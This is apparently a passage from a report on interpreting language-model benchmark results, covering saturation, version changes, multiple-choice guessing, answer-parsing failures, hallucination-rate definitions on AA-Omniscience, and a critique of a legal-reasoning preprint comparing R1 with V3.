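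Testers can also keep some questions secret. Artificial Analysis publishes part of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall, and holds the rest back. When it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so publishing some of the questions doesn't seem to have inflated the scores.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) collected the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models on 52 benchmarks. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of these, including almost every benchmark from before 2024. The other 25 included 15 from 2025 and eight from 2024.

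Deveci and Ataman also found that companies tended to stop reporting a benchmark once their models did well on it. This makes it harder to compare reasoning and general models across generations. Many of the scores for older general models come from tests that developers of current reasoning models no longer run. The newer, harder tests often came out after developers had largely stopped building general models to compete for top scores.

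The 80% threshold is a rough guide. A test with many wrong reference answers may stop distinguishing between models before scores reach 80%, while one with reliable answers may still do so at 95%. It is also often unclear whether high scores come from better models or from test questions that leaked into their training data.

Benchmark scores are only comparable if they come from the same version. Testers respond to saturation by removing easy questions, which changes the scale. Most models scored lower on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience than on the original for this reason alone. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a…* reports that the top score on the Intelligence Index was 50 in version 4.0, down from 73 in the previous version. Rankings can also shift. In early September 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Artificial Analysis as saying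 that GPT-6 Astra was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on this index. Within about a week, Artificial Analysis reported that the two models were level, probably because it had revised the index.

### Answer format

Multiple-choice questions make differences between models look smaller, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among m options, its expected score is

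k + (1 − k) ÷ m

Suppose one model can answer 60% of the questions without guessing and another can answer 80%, and both pick at random on the rest. With no options to choose from, they score 20 points apart. With four options they score 70% and 85%, and on yes-or-no questions 80% and 90%. The gap in scores shrinks to 15 points and then to 10, although the difference in ability is the same.

The program that reads the answers can affect scores more than the options do. Hariri and colleagues ran 27 models on MMLU-Pro with a strict program that looked for the final option letter. They also ran them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, with a more flexible program. The table shows the percentage scores of a general Qwen2.5 model and three of the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

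| Model | MMLU-Pro, strict | BIG-Bench Hard, flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 67.1 | 56.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 46.0 | 81.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3.1 | 26.0 |

Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that guesses at random should score at least 10%. The two smallest models scored less than that, which is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge. They probably failed to state their answer in the required format or ran out of tokens before reaching it. It is unclear which, because Hariri and colleagues did not record why each response ended.

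The same problem may affect the 32-billion-parameter models. The distilled reasoning model trails the general one by 21 points on MMLU-Pro, which the strict program marked, and leads it by 25 on the other benchmark, which the flexible program marked. The two benchmarks test different things, so the marking cannot explain the whole reversal. But a reader who saw only the MMLU-Pro scores might wrongly conclude that reasoning training had cost the model a third of its knowledge.

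A score below chance is an obvious warning that the grading program may be failing to read a model's answers. If a strict program misses only a tenth of a good model's answers, the problem is harder to notice unless the testers report how many answers it could not read. Letter-only prompts can distort a comparison in the opposite direction because they stop a general model from writing out its working.

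### Guessing and the base of a hallucination rate

Accuracy rewards guessing. A model that is 20% sure of an answer gains a fifth of a point on average by giving it and nothing by declining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) criticises this incentive and uses a score that subtracts wrong answers:

net score = % answered correctly − % answered wrongly

A guess made with 20% confidence now loses 0.6 points on average (0.2 − 0.8), so the model scores higher if it declines to answer. Guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% sure. In professional work the threshold may be much higher. If a wrong tax deduction does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, a model should give a figure only if it is more than 90% sure.

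The benchmark began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its developers chose them to be difficult for leading models. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly.

Scores have since risen, but the most accurate model still guesses often. On Artificial Analysis' current list, that model is Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% accuracy and a net score of 46, so it must answer about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, which together with its published hallucination rate of 11% implies an accuracy of about 59%.

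| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |

The last column needs care because Artificial Analysis divides the wrong answers by all the responses that were not correct:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly answered + declined)

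Fable 5.1's rate of about 69% therefore means that when the model fails to give a correct answer, it usually gives a wrong one. It doesn't mean that most of its answers are wrong. Zhao and colleagues divide by all questions, which gives a rate of about 22% for the same results. Because the test questions are difficult, neither figure predicts how often the model would be wrong in everyday use.

Calculating the hallucination rate only over questions a model didn't answer correctly can make a better model look worse. Suppose a model with thinking off gets 40% of the questions right and 30% wrong, and declines 30%. Its hallucination rate is 50%. With thinking on, it gets 70% right and 20% wrong, and declines 10%. It gives fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises to 67% because it now correctly answers most of the questions it used to decline.

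A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much either. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny non-reasoning model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer almost every question it would have got wrong.

Hallucination rates from different tests are even harder to compare. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours. On AA-Omniscience, the same model's rate was 51% at maximum effort. Both sources show a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's revised figures put at 9.4% and Artificial Analysis at 92%. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than any of these percentages given without the test used and what the percentage is of.

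### Checking a published claim

Based on 18 datasets, Yu and colleagues write in their preprint on legal reasoning that R1 and o1-preview "demonstrate a clear performance advantage" over the general models and the other reasoning models. Comparing R1 with V3 is the fairest test of this claim.

Yu and colleagues wrote a prompt for each task and adjusted the request settings for each model, so the systems they compared differed in more than their weights. Their score tables don't include token counts or prices, so a law firm could not use them to work out the cost of each additional correct answer.

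R1's overall lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If R1 and V3 were equally good and the datasets were independent, one of them would lead on at least 17 of the 18 datasets only about once in 7,000 times. The true probability is higher because the datasets overlap somewhat, with several involving predicting judgments in criminal cases. Some individual results are much stronger evidence than others. R1 led by 64 questions out of 300 on the Chinese judicial exam, but by one out of 108 on whether a case supports a statement. On New York judicial ethics it led by six out of 292, which would be statistically significant only if R1 correctly answered every question that V3 did.

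The reasoning models' advantage also depends on which general model they are compared with. R1 beat the best of the four general models on 15 of the 18 datasets, and o1-preview did so on 13. This comparison favours the general models, because the best of the four is chosen for each dataset after seeing the results.

Memorised questions could have affected the scores, since many of the tasks come from public datasets that are older than the models. The judicial exam questions, for example, come from a collection published in 2019. R1 and V3 share a base model, so anything it had memorised should have helped both, but R1's later training could have included similar questions. Replacing the correct options on the judicial exam, as Bedi and colleagues did on MedQA, would show how much of the 21-point lead depends on familiar answers.

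Saturation can narrow the gap between models, and a test's format can widen it. On the question of statistical evidence, the four general models already scored between 84% and 91%, which left R1 little room to lead. On the judicial exam, all-or-nothing marking may have enlarged R1's lead.

None of these scores separates a wrong answer from a refusal. In *Lovern v. Edwards*, R1 guessed what the case was about and answered anyway. R1's higher accuracy therefore doesn't show how often either R1 or V3 would give a lawyer a confident wrong answer.

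The figures support a narrower claim than the preprint makes. R1 is better than V3 at Chinese exam questions and probably at applying an English legal text included in the prompt, but the two models do not differ measurably in how well they recall English-language cases.
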